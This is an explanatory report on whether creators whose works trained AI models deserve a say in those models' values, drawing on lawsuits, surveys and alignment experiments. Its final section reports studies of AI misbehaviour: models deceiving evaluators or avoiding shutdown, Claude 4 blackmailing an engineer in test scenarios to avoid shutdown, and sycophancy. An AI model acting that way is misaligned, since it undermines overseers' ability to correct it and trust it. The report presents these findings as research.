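# Do authors and artists whose works trained AI models have a claim to shape the models' values?

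## What are authors and artists claiming, and where are a model's values set?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train generative AI models on very large collections of human-made material, including books, journalism, paintings, photographs, computer code and forum posts. They took most of this material without asking the people who made it. Anyone whose work is in a model's training data, with or without consent, is a contributor to that model. The dispute between contributors and developers has mostly been about permission and payment, and much of it has gone to court. *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap* (Guo, Schnitzler and Gero, 2026) puts the number of copyright suits against AI companies at over 70 by early 2026.

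Whether supplying training material gives contributors any say in choosing a model's values is a different question, and it gets far less attention. "Values" here means only the priorities a finished model shows in its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses or accepts, which kinds of answer it favours, and which considerations it gives more weight. People at the developer do a great deal to choose these priorities.

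### What a novelist might ask for

In one of the best-known American lawsuits, the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Associated Press, *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books*, 2026). Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. If a novelist in Bartz's position finds her book in a training set and asks what the developer owes her, she could mean any of five things.

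1. A payment claim is a claim to money for the use of her work.
2. A credit claim is a claim to acknowledgement as one of the people whose work went into the model, or as the source of a particular answer.
3. A consent claim is a claim to decide whether developers may train on her work at all.
4. A use condition is a limit that she attaches to what a model trained on her work may do, or to what people may use it for. She might allow training but rule out imitations of her style, or military use.
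5. A voice claim is a claim to take part in deciding the model's values.

Creators usually sum up their demands as the three Cs: consent, credit and compensation. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, say that Monica Boţa-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous peoples' cultural property. Guo and colleagues trace it to the Cultural Intellectual Property Rights Initiative, which drew it up for dealings with the custodians of traditional knowledge. The original claimants were therefore communities protecting something they held in common, rather than individual copyright holders such as novelists. The phrase covers the first three items on the list but not the last two. Some people in the AI debate have added a fourth C, control, but the word could mean either a use condition or a voice claim, and a developer could grant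 one without the other.

The Bartz case shows how separate the five can be. The writers got money, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California estimated at about $3,000 a work in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation that comes to $3,127 after lawyers' fees and costs. An author whose publishing contract is still in force normally splits this equally with the publisher, so the novelist can expect about $1,560 for her book.

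Several class members also asked the court for other things. One wanted Anthropic to attribute sources in Claude's answers, which is a credit claim. Another wanted the company to delete its models, and a third wanted an end to training on scanned books. Both are in substance consent claims. The court replied that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. None of the requests the court described concerned Claude's values.

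Kyi and colleagues cite studies in which creative workers gave up money in exchange for attribution. US copyright law gives them no enforceable right to attribution, while most other countries protect it as one of an author's moral rights.

If Anthropic had instead written to the novelist first, offered a fee and received her signature, it would have fully met her consent and payment claims. The model could still write hundreds of rival thrillers, or propaganda for a government she detests, and she would have no complaint in contract unless the licence limited such uses. Even with that limit, Anthropic's staff would decide without her how the model should weigh a user's privacy against a stranger's safety, or how bluntly it should answer a frightened patient. A developer could also invite novelists to help write its model's rules while using their books without permission or payment, which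 would give them a voice but none of the three Cs.

### How a developer makes a model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer collects an enormous body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token which really came next becomes a little more probable. Over the whole collection, the procedure tries to make this sum small:

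−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to xₜ, the token that came next. A novel supplies perhaps a hundred thousand terms to a sum of trillions. The author's convictions affect the sum only as far as they help predict her words, and a persuasive villain's speech counts in the same way as a passage in which the author speaks for herself.

After pretraining, a model can continue a sermon or a ransom note, but it has no settled way of responding to a person. Post-training, the later stages of training, gives it one. In a common method, people compare or grade the model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The resulting values build up from thousands of small judgements, so nobody has to write them down. In 2023, Anthropic described an alternative in *Claude's Constitution*, where the developer states the values explicitly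 in a document and trains the model to follow it. Anthropic calls such a document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, short for model specification.

By the developers' own account, these documents now matter a good deal. Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. In the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls the text the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave, and wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with it. But a document affects a model only when the developer turns it into examples and scores. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* makes the fair criticism that the text is often deliberately hedged, so much depends on the training process, and Anthropic has published little about that.

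People therefore influence a model's values at several points. Staff choose the texts for pretraining, raters grade answers, a small group writes the constitution, and engineers decide how to train on it. How much of the contributors' outlook survives these steps is an empirical question. A voice claim could apply to any of these points, but the constitution is the obvious choice, because there the developer states the intended values in words that outsiders can read and dispute.

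### Who writes the documents

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models" among its authors. The acknowledgements include Anthropic colleagues, external reviewers and the people who train Claude, but not the writers whose work Claude learned from.

Outsiders had some part in Claude's constitution. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that external experts in fields including law and psychology helped Anthropic. Anthropic also said it published the text partly to get feedback, and hoped that an outside community would form to criticise such documents. *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, responds to that hope by arguing that Anthropic should anchor its ethical terms in human rights law.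 The blog Open Thinkering makes a complaint closer to the subject of this report, that Anthropic picked the experts and decided which values mattered most, while the communities that would live with the results had no decision-making power.

Anthropic has experimented with a more open process. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it had about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution and then trained a model on it. The participants agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas and wanted something different in others. The Claude that customers used at the time relied on a constitution that employees had curated.

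OpenAI's language is more inviting. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour and says that OpenAI wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". In practice, the public's role in shaping it has been fairly limited. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put the text in the public domain, so that anyone may copy or adapt it, and invited comments from the community. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said that it wanted much broader public input in future. The overview of the October 2025 version, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, promises continuous updates based on feedback and on what OpenAI learns from serving its users.

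Through these channels, the companies listen to people because of their relevant expertise, because they belong to the public, or because they use the product. A novelist can send in a comment like anybody else, and some of Anthropic's unnamed reviewers may well have published books. But none of these channels gives people a greater say because their work is in the training data.

### What the courts have decided

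American copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, but the defence of fair use allows some copying without permission. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market or value. The first factor includes how "transformative" the use is, meaning how far it serves a new purpose.

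In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and so was scanning purchased print books for an internal library. Downloading pirated copies and keeping them in that library was not, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). Under this ruling, a developer may buy a paperback of the novelist's book, scan it and train on it, even if she objects.

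Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The money is compensation for downloading and copying pirated books, so it doesn't set a price for training. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, a writer can collect $3,000 for a copy that contributed nothing to Claude. Class members also keep any claims they have over what Anthropic's models produce, and over the company's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

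By 2 September, Writer Beware had recorded three notices of appeal in the case. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and the third from a class member who objected, among other things, to the exclusion of books without a registered copyright. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits.

The June 2025 ruling in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit over the training of Meta's Llama models, also favoured the developer, but on narrower grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he also warned that the defence might fail in a better-prepared case because of "market dilution", the concern that a flood of machine-written books could depress the market for human ones. The authors are still pursuing a claim that Meta passed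 pirated books on to other people while downloading them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In July 2026 the judge made them wait to appeal the fair use ruling, according to Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026). In October he took over three more author suits against the company, the ones named in the title of PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

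The first ruling from a federal appeals court, on 29 September 2026, favoured the copyright owner. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that ROSS Intelligence trained a competing legal search engine on Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. The court rejected the fair use defence and found that ROSS had harmed, among other things, the developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. That reasoning should help other rights holders claim payment. But the ROSS product only retrieved existing passages from judicial opinions, and the judges expressly distinguished it from generative AI.

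The larger case, now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, consolidates lawsuits by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked the judge to rule on fair use without a trial, and he has accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The two sides finished their written arguments in November, and the court had not yet set a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October (Atkins, 2026, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). As of December 2026, no federal appeals court has decided whether training a generative model on books is fair use.

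All of these cases are about copying and the financial harm it causes. None of the four fair use factors concerns what a model refuses or endorses. There is a small overlap with model behaviour, since a developer that fears a suit over song lyrics has a reason to train its model not to recite them. Beyond that, a judge could rule for the authors on every point without changing the constitution or the Model Spec. Victory would give authors the power to withhold their work or sell access to it. They could then try to bargain for use conditions, or even for a say when a developer revises its document, but they would be bargaining as sellers. No court has taken up the moral and political question of whether a developer owes contributors a say because they contributed.

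Copyright is also a poor guide to who the claimants would be. The Bartz class includes publishers, but it excludes people who wrote forum posts and any book that wasn't registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The cases also don't help determine how much say a contributor might have, which could range from a right to comment to a vote or a veto. Does contributing to a model's training data give anyone a claim to a say in its values, and if so, who has that claim and how strong is it?

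## What do creators ask for when they are asked?

Since 2023, academics, unions, publishers and the British government have asked many thousands of writers, artists, performers and programmers about AI training. Nearly everyone who answers wants developers to ask permission, and most want money. Opinions on credit are more mixed. Very few ask for a say in a model's values, though hardly anyone has offered them one.

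### Who answered

The most detailed evidence comes from two interview studies. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada for about an hour each. The writers produced novels, memoirs, journalism, poetry and fan fiction, and 11 of them earned most of their income from creative work. The researchers chose people for variety, including eight who used language models regularly, so the study is good evidence of writers' reasons but poor evidence of how common each reason is. During the study, the researchers added a question about what kind of organisation was training the model, because they found that some writers cared a great deal about it.

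Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 people: seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. Their average age was under 29, and 12 were company employees. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. They warn that people with strong opinions, or with jobs secure enough to let them talk, may have been more willing to volunteer.

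The surveys covered more people than the interviews, but in less detail. In late 2024 the MIT Press, an academic publisher, surveyed about 6,000 of its authors because it wanted guidance for its own licensing deals. It received just over 850 replies, a response rate of about 14 per cent. Brand, Carrera and colleagues reported the results on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing. The report's four authors include Amy Brand, the press's director, and Katy Gero, the first author of the interview study with 33 writers.

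In Britain, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 editors, agents and other people in the book trade, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. For a second report, published in December 2026, she interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies and ran a workshop for 35 practitioners, policy experts and officials, according to News Anyway. *Brave New World?*, by Rachel Drury, draws on a survey of some 10,000 creators. The Society of Authors, the performers' union Equity and bodies for musicians, illustrators and photographers joined the panel at its launch (Vaz, 2026, *Brave New World?*).

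None of these surveys shows what the average creator thinks, because people decided for themselves whether to reply. According to the law firm Wiggin, 99 per cent of Drury's respondents said that someone had scraped their work without their consent. In Collett's survey, 59 per cent of novelists said they knew that developers had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. Differences in wording and in who was surveyed may explain some of the gap, but neither group was in a good position to know. Writers can sometimes find their books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers used for training, as one of Gero's interviewees did, but they have to guess about most other material. Collett's second report suggests that creators still have little or no idea how companies use their work, so the 99 per cent figure is better evidence of what respondents suspected than of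 how many had their work scraped.

### Permission

The most consistent finding is that creators oppose training without permission. Gero and colleagues report that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023 and found that nearly all opposed it. In Collett's survey, 86 per cent favoured an opt-in rule, under which developers may train only on works whose authors have agreed, according to The Independent.

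The academic authors were more willing to negotiate. Half were open to licensing their books for training, on conditions, and about 10 per cent were undecided. Only 3 per cent would accept training without consent, payment or attribution, and another 3 per cent would accept it with attribution alone. The remaining third or so presumably includes the author who replied "HELL NO". These figures are compatible with the Guild's, since a writer who objects to developers taking her book may still agree to license it to them.

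The British government ran a consultation on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers the consultation's four policy options, all of which concern copyright and training. The government originally preferred an exception to copyright with "rights reservation", which would let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. Of the 10,112 responses to the online survey, 3 per cent backed this option, while 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, News Anyway reports. These percentages include technology companies as well as creators, and they leave out roughly 1,400 responses that arrived by other routes. The government gave up its preference in March 2026, but it has not formally ruled out an exception for commercial training.

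Almost all of the people Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to ask permission, explain in plain terms how they would use the work and how long they would keep it, and allow enough time for a decision. Some would agree now but refuse later. One freelance writer didn't mind training for now, but worried about models eventually writing a convincing novel. Kyi and colleagues therefore recommend that companies ask again as the technology changes. Employees doubted that they could refuse at all, and a few thought nobody needed to ask them because the company had paid for their code and owned it.

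The writers in Gero's study expected other writers to learn from them and even imitate them, and they didn't believe that every use of their work required consent. One novelist described their own work as the product of everything they had absorbed. But training AI on their work felt different to the writers, and a romance novelist compared it to foreign rights, which an author negotiates as part of a publishing contract.

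The writers' answers often depended on who was training the model and for what purpose. The researchers described a company that charges a subscription, then asked how the writer would feel if the developer were a university laboratory or a non-profit offering free access worldwide. Many writers distinguished between organisations that could afford to pay them and non-profits, although professionals were likely to want payment either way. A poet said that knowing "the end result" would make opting in much more attractive. Most of the 33 writers did not object in principle to training on creative writing. Gero and colleagues conclude that the imbalance of power with large companies bothers writers more than the technology does.

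Creators also ask for disclosure, because they can't give or refuse permission without knowing what a developer wants to take or has already taken. According to Gero and colleagues, most of the more than 400 visual artists Lovato and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought developers should disclose their training data. The people Collett consulted want the law to make AI companies name the copyrighted works they train on. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee on communications, pressed ministers for such a law in May 2026. She argued that the "best practice" the government planned instead would do little for licensing or enforcement. Although the British argument has been about licences, a public list of training works would also help creators who want a say in models' values, because nobody can consult contributors without knowing who they are.

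### Payment and credit

All 20 of Kyi's participants wanted payment. Many employees thought their salary covered this while they stayed in the job, but wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. Payment was not enough for personal projects. A product designer who hardly cared what happened to his work designs said he would never want anyone to profit from things he had made for himself.

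Among Gero's writers, professionals were the most likely to name payment as the form of respect they expected. A poet who had earned $20 from poetry in a lifetime felt ambivalent about AI's effect on a writing career. Several doubted that individual payments would be large enough to matter, and one journalist said, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents". Another writer suggested something like stock options, which would rise with the company's value. Another thought the moral course was a grant or a tax to offset the disruption, rather than payments to everyone whose work had gone into the model.

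The academic authors disagreed widely about price. Some expected about as much as a book had earned from all its sales, some asked for hundreds of thousands of dollars a book, and others expected pennies. Many wanted their publisher to get a share because university presses are short of money.

Collective schemes have a fair amount of support. In Collett's survey, 48 per cent favoured collective licensing through an industry body. The CREAATIF project, announced in Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future*, consulted 335 freelance creative workers in partnership with four British unions. The university's *CREAATIF Research Recommendations Report* recommends enforcing creators' existing ownership rights and redistributing some of the revenue from generative AI. Unlike an ordinary payment claim, a tax or general fund of this kind would compensate people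 for damage to their trade, largely regardless of whose work a developer had used.

Creators disagree more about credit. Some of Kyi's participants wanted it. Others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter or that it belonged to their employer, and some preferred to keep their names away from whatever the model might produce. At least six of Gero's writers wanted credit, though one of them thought no user would read a list of 864,000 contributors. A fan fiction writer made the more practical suggestion that the model point out which works had most influenced a particular answer.

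Most of the academic authors wanted attribution whenever their work significantly informed an answer, and many said that publishers should withhold the data from developers who couldn't provide it. Citation matters in scholarship because it shows readers where a claim came from and who stands behind it. Ordinary pretraining makes attribution difficult because it leaves no link from a generated sentence back to a source. Brand and colleagues point to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents while the model is answering and can link the answer to them. That would credit those documents, but not the much larger body of text from which the model learned to write.

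### Limits on use

The writers Gero interviewed set many conditions on how a model could be used, but had little hope that most of them would be met. Several would gladly contribute to a model that supported literacy or helped people with no other access to education. A fantasy novelist would consider consenting if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but called this "an impossible ask" because users would lie about whether they were writing a novel. A writer with experience of language models thought auditors might monitor big companies but not everyone who releases a small model. Others expected the companies to break their promises.

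Some creators worried about particular harms. An essayist who had written throughout their gender transitions trusted human readers with the early work, which appears online with its date and context. They feared that a model would remove that information and that someone could use the writing against their community. One of Kyi's participants, a designer, would be furious if a far-right group generated images with a model trained on his work. A few academic authors pointed out that researchers work under ethical approvals, and that nothing guarantees a model's later output will comply with them.

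Performers have turned this kind of demand into a legal proposal. More than 5,000 members of Equity signed an open letter asking the government for legal control over AI replicas of a person's face or voice, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*. Under Equity's plan, a performer could license a replica for a stated purpose and period, and anyone, performer or not, could object to an unauthorised one. The letter covers political impersonation and non-consensual deepfakes as well as commercial exploitation. Collett calls for similar legislation. The government has promised to consult on digital replicas but has not committed to new rights.

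Equity's proposal combines a consent claim with a use condition. It would affect models' behaviour, since a developer might have to train its model to refuse requests for a living actor's voice. But people would hold this right because of their faces and voices, whether or not their recordings were in the training data. The proposal therefore gives little support to the idea that people should control what a model does because they contributed to its training data.

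### Jobs and labels

Two other common demands fit none of the five claims. The first is to protect creative work as a way of making a living. In Collett's survey, 51 per cent of novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 39 per cent said it had already reduced their income, and 85 per cent expected it to do so in future. One of Gero's romance novelists had asked a financial adviser how soon she could retire. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, with generative AI among the main issues.

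The other demand is that platforms label or filter machine-made work. Kyi's participants wanted this partly because buyers can't tell it from human work and partly because it clutters the image libraries that designers pay to use. One graphic designer complained about the time she lost searching through pictures that were "trying to pass as not-AI".

Consent and payment would not meet either demand. A model trained only on books by willing, well-paid authors could compete with novelists just as hard, and it would take work from them whether or not they had contributed. Such complaints are a reason to consult creators as people affected by AI policy, rather than as contributors to the models.

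### A say over the models

Kyi and colleagues write in a heading that creative workers "want a say" in how generative AI is used and governed, but the two short paragraphs of evidence below it are less direct. Some participants felt left out of discussions about AI at work. Some found it hard to communicate their concerns to other groups, especially the people who build the technology and those with the power to decide how to use it. Very few belonged to a union. The only participant quoted there, a senior visual artist, says that artists are bad at explaining to others why their work matters.

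The first of these complaints is about workplace matters, such as whether a studio adopts an image generator and whether anybody asks the illustrators beforehand. The second does concern the people who make models, but the artist wants them to understand the value of art. Nobody in the passage discusses what a model should refuse, or how it should weigh one person's interests against another's. Kyi and colleagues go on to recommend that creative workers have representation with employers, publishers, freelance platforms and governments, but they don't list the people who write a model's constitution.

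Gero and colleagues found something closer to a claim to a voice. The writers who would have liked to support literacy also complained that they had no control over who makes models or what the models are for. The researchers interpret this as a wish to be involved in making models, and they list involvement, along with consent, compensation and credit, as a form of respect that writers want. They also report that most of the writers would trust only other writers to steer the creation of language models. But the questions in the published interview guide were who would best advocate for the writers' interests and whom they trusted to do so, so "steer" seems to be the researchers' word. It could easily mean choosing a model's texts and purpose without setting the rules for its answers. The researchers recommend that writers form political communities to decide how others use their work, which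 is again mainly about consent and use.

Other writers hoped to influence models by being in the training data. A journalist and novelist who had never used a model was delighted to have had "an influence on the way this machine thinks", and thought it a better claim to a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Two writers from under-represented racial groups were keen to contribute, and one said the models needed more diversity. But a Black writer feared that a model blending everybody's work would encourage a supposedly universal art with race removed, to the benefit of white people. Two more writers worried about the models' political biases. In the passages that Gero and colleagues quote, none of these writers asks to help decide what happens after pretraining.

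The academic authors made one request that a developer could put straight into a model specification. Some would be more comfortable if AI systems had to meet the same standards on attribution and plagiarism as human authors. This demand concerns how a model should behave and is based on the values of a profession. But they wanted it as a licence term, so it is a use condition. If a developer accepted it, the academics would have settled one rule in advance but would have no part in deciding the rest.

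### Whether anyone offered them one

Creators therefore rarely make a voice claim in the strict sense. The closest examples are the wish for involvement that Gero and colleagues describe and, less certainly, the complaints that Kyi and colleagues report. Neither study counts how many people expressed them.

The questions explain part of this. Gero and colleagues prepared a list of possible consent conditions to prompt their interviewees. It included three kinds of payment, three kinds of credit, and free or exclusive access to the finished model, as well as limits to educational, non-competing or non-commercial use. It did not include a vote, a seat on a panel or even a right to comment on the model's behaviour. Kyi and colleagues asked participants who would allow training about notice, attribution and pay. Much of the remaining interview covered their employers' policies, which may be why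 the say participants wanted was a say at work. The MIT Press asked directly only about licensing deals. Respondents to the British consultation could support any of four approaches to copyright, none of which addressed who should choose a model's values.

But the questionnaires don't explain everything, because both interview studies included open questions. Gero and colleagues asked under what conditions, if any, a writer would consent, and Kyi and colleagues asked what companies could do to treat creative work more ethically. The academic authors surveyed about licences volunteered worries about misinformation, energy use and inequality, so they could also have raised the question of who writes the model's rules. Gero and colleagues revised their interview guide five times to include themes that emerged from the interviews, but the final version has no question about helping to decide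 how a model behaves. The researchers would probably have added one if writers had pressed this subject as hard as the question of who was training the model. This is some evidence that a say in values was not a leading concern for most people.

That creators didn't ask for a say in models' values is weaker evidence that they wouldn't want one. The writers Gero interviewed thought even the familiar demands were impractical, because developers could never get everyone's consent, the payments would be tiny, and nobody would read the credits. None of them expected a technology company to invite them into its upper ranks, and several had stopped paying attention to language models. People who expect so little don't usually ask for more. They may also not have known there was anything more to ask for. Both sets of interviews took place well before Anthropic published its January 2026 constitution,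 and few novelists can have known then that developers wrote such documents.

So campaigners don't have the evidence to say that authors are demanding a role in writing these documents, and developers have no better grounds for treating authors' silence as a refusal. A fairly cheap survey could clear up much of the uncertainty by showing contributors a page from a constitution, asking whether they wanted any part in revising it, and then asking how much of their fee they would give up to get it.

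## Do the works in a training set shape what a model values?

Contributors have a stronger case for a say in a model's values if their works helped form those values than if the works taught the model only grammar, facts and a range of styles, and the developer added the values afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested parts of this question by changing models' training text and measuring how the models then behaved.

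One hypothesis is that a model picks up attitudes along with language during pretraining, and that post-training only adjusts them. If so, two models pretrained on different texts should behave differently even after identical post-training. Another hypothesis is that pretraining provides abilities and knowledge, and post-training determines how the model uses them. In that case, changing the texts should change a model's knowledge and little else, while different post-training could make two copies of one pretrained model behave in opposite ways. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since a model might absorb an attitude from its texts and then easily lose it in post-training.

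### Changing how the texts portray AI

The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards. Each learned from roughly 550 billion tokens, and the researchers varied only the text about AI. They left the first model's text alone. For the second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For the third, they added documents in which AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high, and for the fourth, documents in which AI systems behaved well. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the total, and language models wrote them as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

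The researchers then gave the models thousands of two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own aims. Finally, they gave all four models the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the "misaligned" option, such as deceiving its evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The last two columns differ in the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before a conversation.

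| Training text | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI made a difference of 36 points before post-training and 25 to 29 points after it. They also helped on questions from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the artificial documents. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier for post-training to target. A novelist therefore can't assume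 that a book about a treacherous machine makes models more treacherous.

The filtered model is the most relevant to contributors, because the filter removed text from the ordinary web, while language models wrote the added text. Removing the web text lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points before post-training and by 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the system prompt. This is decent evidence that what people write about AI affects how a small model behaves. But the filter caught only 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The experiment doesn't show whether love stories, court reports or software manuals affect a model's values, because all four models learned from them.

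The effect was also narrow. On personality questionnaires, the four models hardly differed in traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in narcissism and similar traits. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their post-training was simpler than what large developers use.

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same artificial documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a short stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model still learns by predicting text. They then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the documents still had the expected effect, though a smaller one. In ordinary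 chat, models trained on good and bad portrayals of AI behaved about equally well on most tests. On tasks that required software tools, the researchers couldn't distinguish these models on average from one that had seen neither set. The experiment included no safety training, so that can't explain why the effect faded. OpenAI notes that documents added earlier, or in larger numbers, might have had a more lasting effect.

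Filtering seems to have a firmer effect on knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The resulting models lacked much of that knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore it, but kept their general abilities. This fits the view that pretraining mainly provides knowledge, although the experiment didn't test values.

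### Science fiction and blackmail

Anthropic's researchers give fiction a larger role. In tests using invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame gaps in the company's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They argue that Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI from its pretraining text, which they think most likely came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they didn't trace the behaviour to particular books.

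The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers.

Tice and colleagues tried novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a version of Huckleberry Finn with a "happy and steadfast AI companion". These had far less effect than documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because so much of a novel is plot and scenery, or because a small model couldn't apply the lesson to other situations. Anthropic's stories narrated the characters' reasons for acting well, which may have helped, but Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the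 stories matter.

Anthropic's result is evidence that fiction can change a model's attitudes. But a language model wrote the stories, under instructions to portray an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution. If science fiction writers gave Claude bad habits, Anthropic could correct many of those habits by writing its own fiction, without any novelist's help.

### How easily post-training wins

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the two influences against each other. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model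 followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the last stage after replacing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This time the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A model can evidently learn from documents to profess a value without acting on it.

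This is strong evidence that a little post-training can reverse a priority, at least in an artificial task. It is weaker evidence about values such as honesty, because those appear throughout human writing, while the charter appeared only in documents the researchers generated. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect large developers to have better methods.

Two other results suggest that post-training matters more. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks when two families of open models, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3, acquire their particular patterns of sycophancy, the habit of giving way to users who push back. A model's responses to such pressure during pretraining explained at most a further 14 per cent of the variation in the finished model's pattern. That figure rose only in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues varied only the examples they used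 to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4. Misconduct fell from 22 to 15 per cent when the AI in the examples simply resisted temptation, and to about 3 per cent when it also reasoned well about ethics.

Comparisons of finished public models are harder to interpret. Tice and colleagues put their questions to three models of about seven billion parameters. OLMo-3 chose the misaligned option 15 per cent of the time, OLMo-2 17 per cent and Meta's Llama-2 44 per cent. These models differ in both their pretraining text and their post-training, so we can't tell from the scores which is responsible. The same problem affects comparisons of commercial chatbots' refusals or political leanings, because their developers don't publish enough about either stage. None of the experiments described here measured political lean.

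Developers treat a model's values as something they can choose, and they describe their choices in constitutions and specifications. Anthropic says that its constitution covers only its general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The company presumably doesn't collect new pretraining text for each specialised model, so it probably gets different behaviour from much the same text.

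### Concepts, default attitudes and priorities

Much of the apparent conflict goes away if we separate three kinds of influence that "shaping values" can cover. Texts can supply the concepts in which a model expresses values, such as tact, betrayal or false hope. They can supply default attitudes, which guide the model where post-training hasn't clearly taught it how to respond. Or they can set priorities, such as whether honesty should outweigh comfort when a frightened patient asks about a diagnosis.

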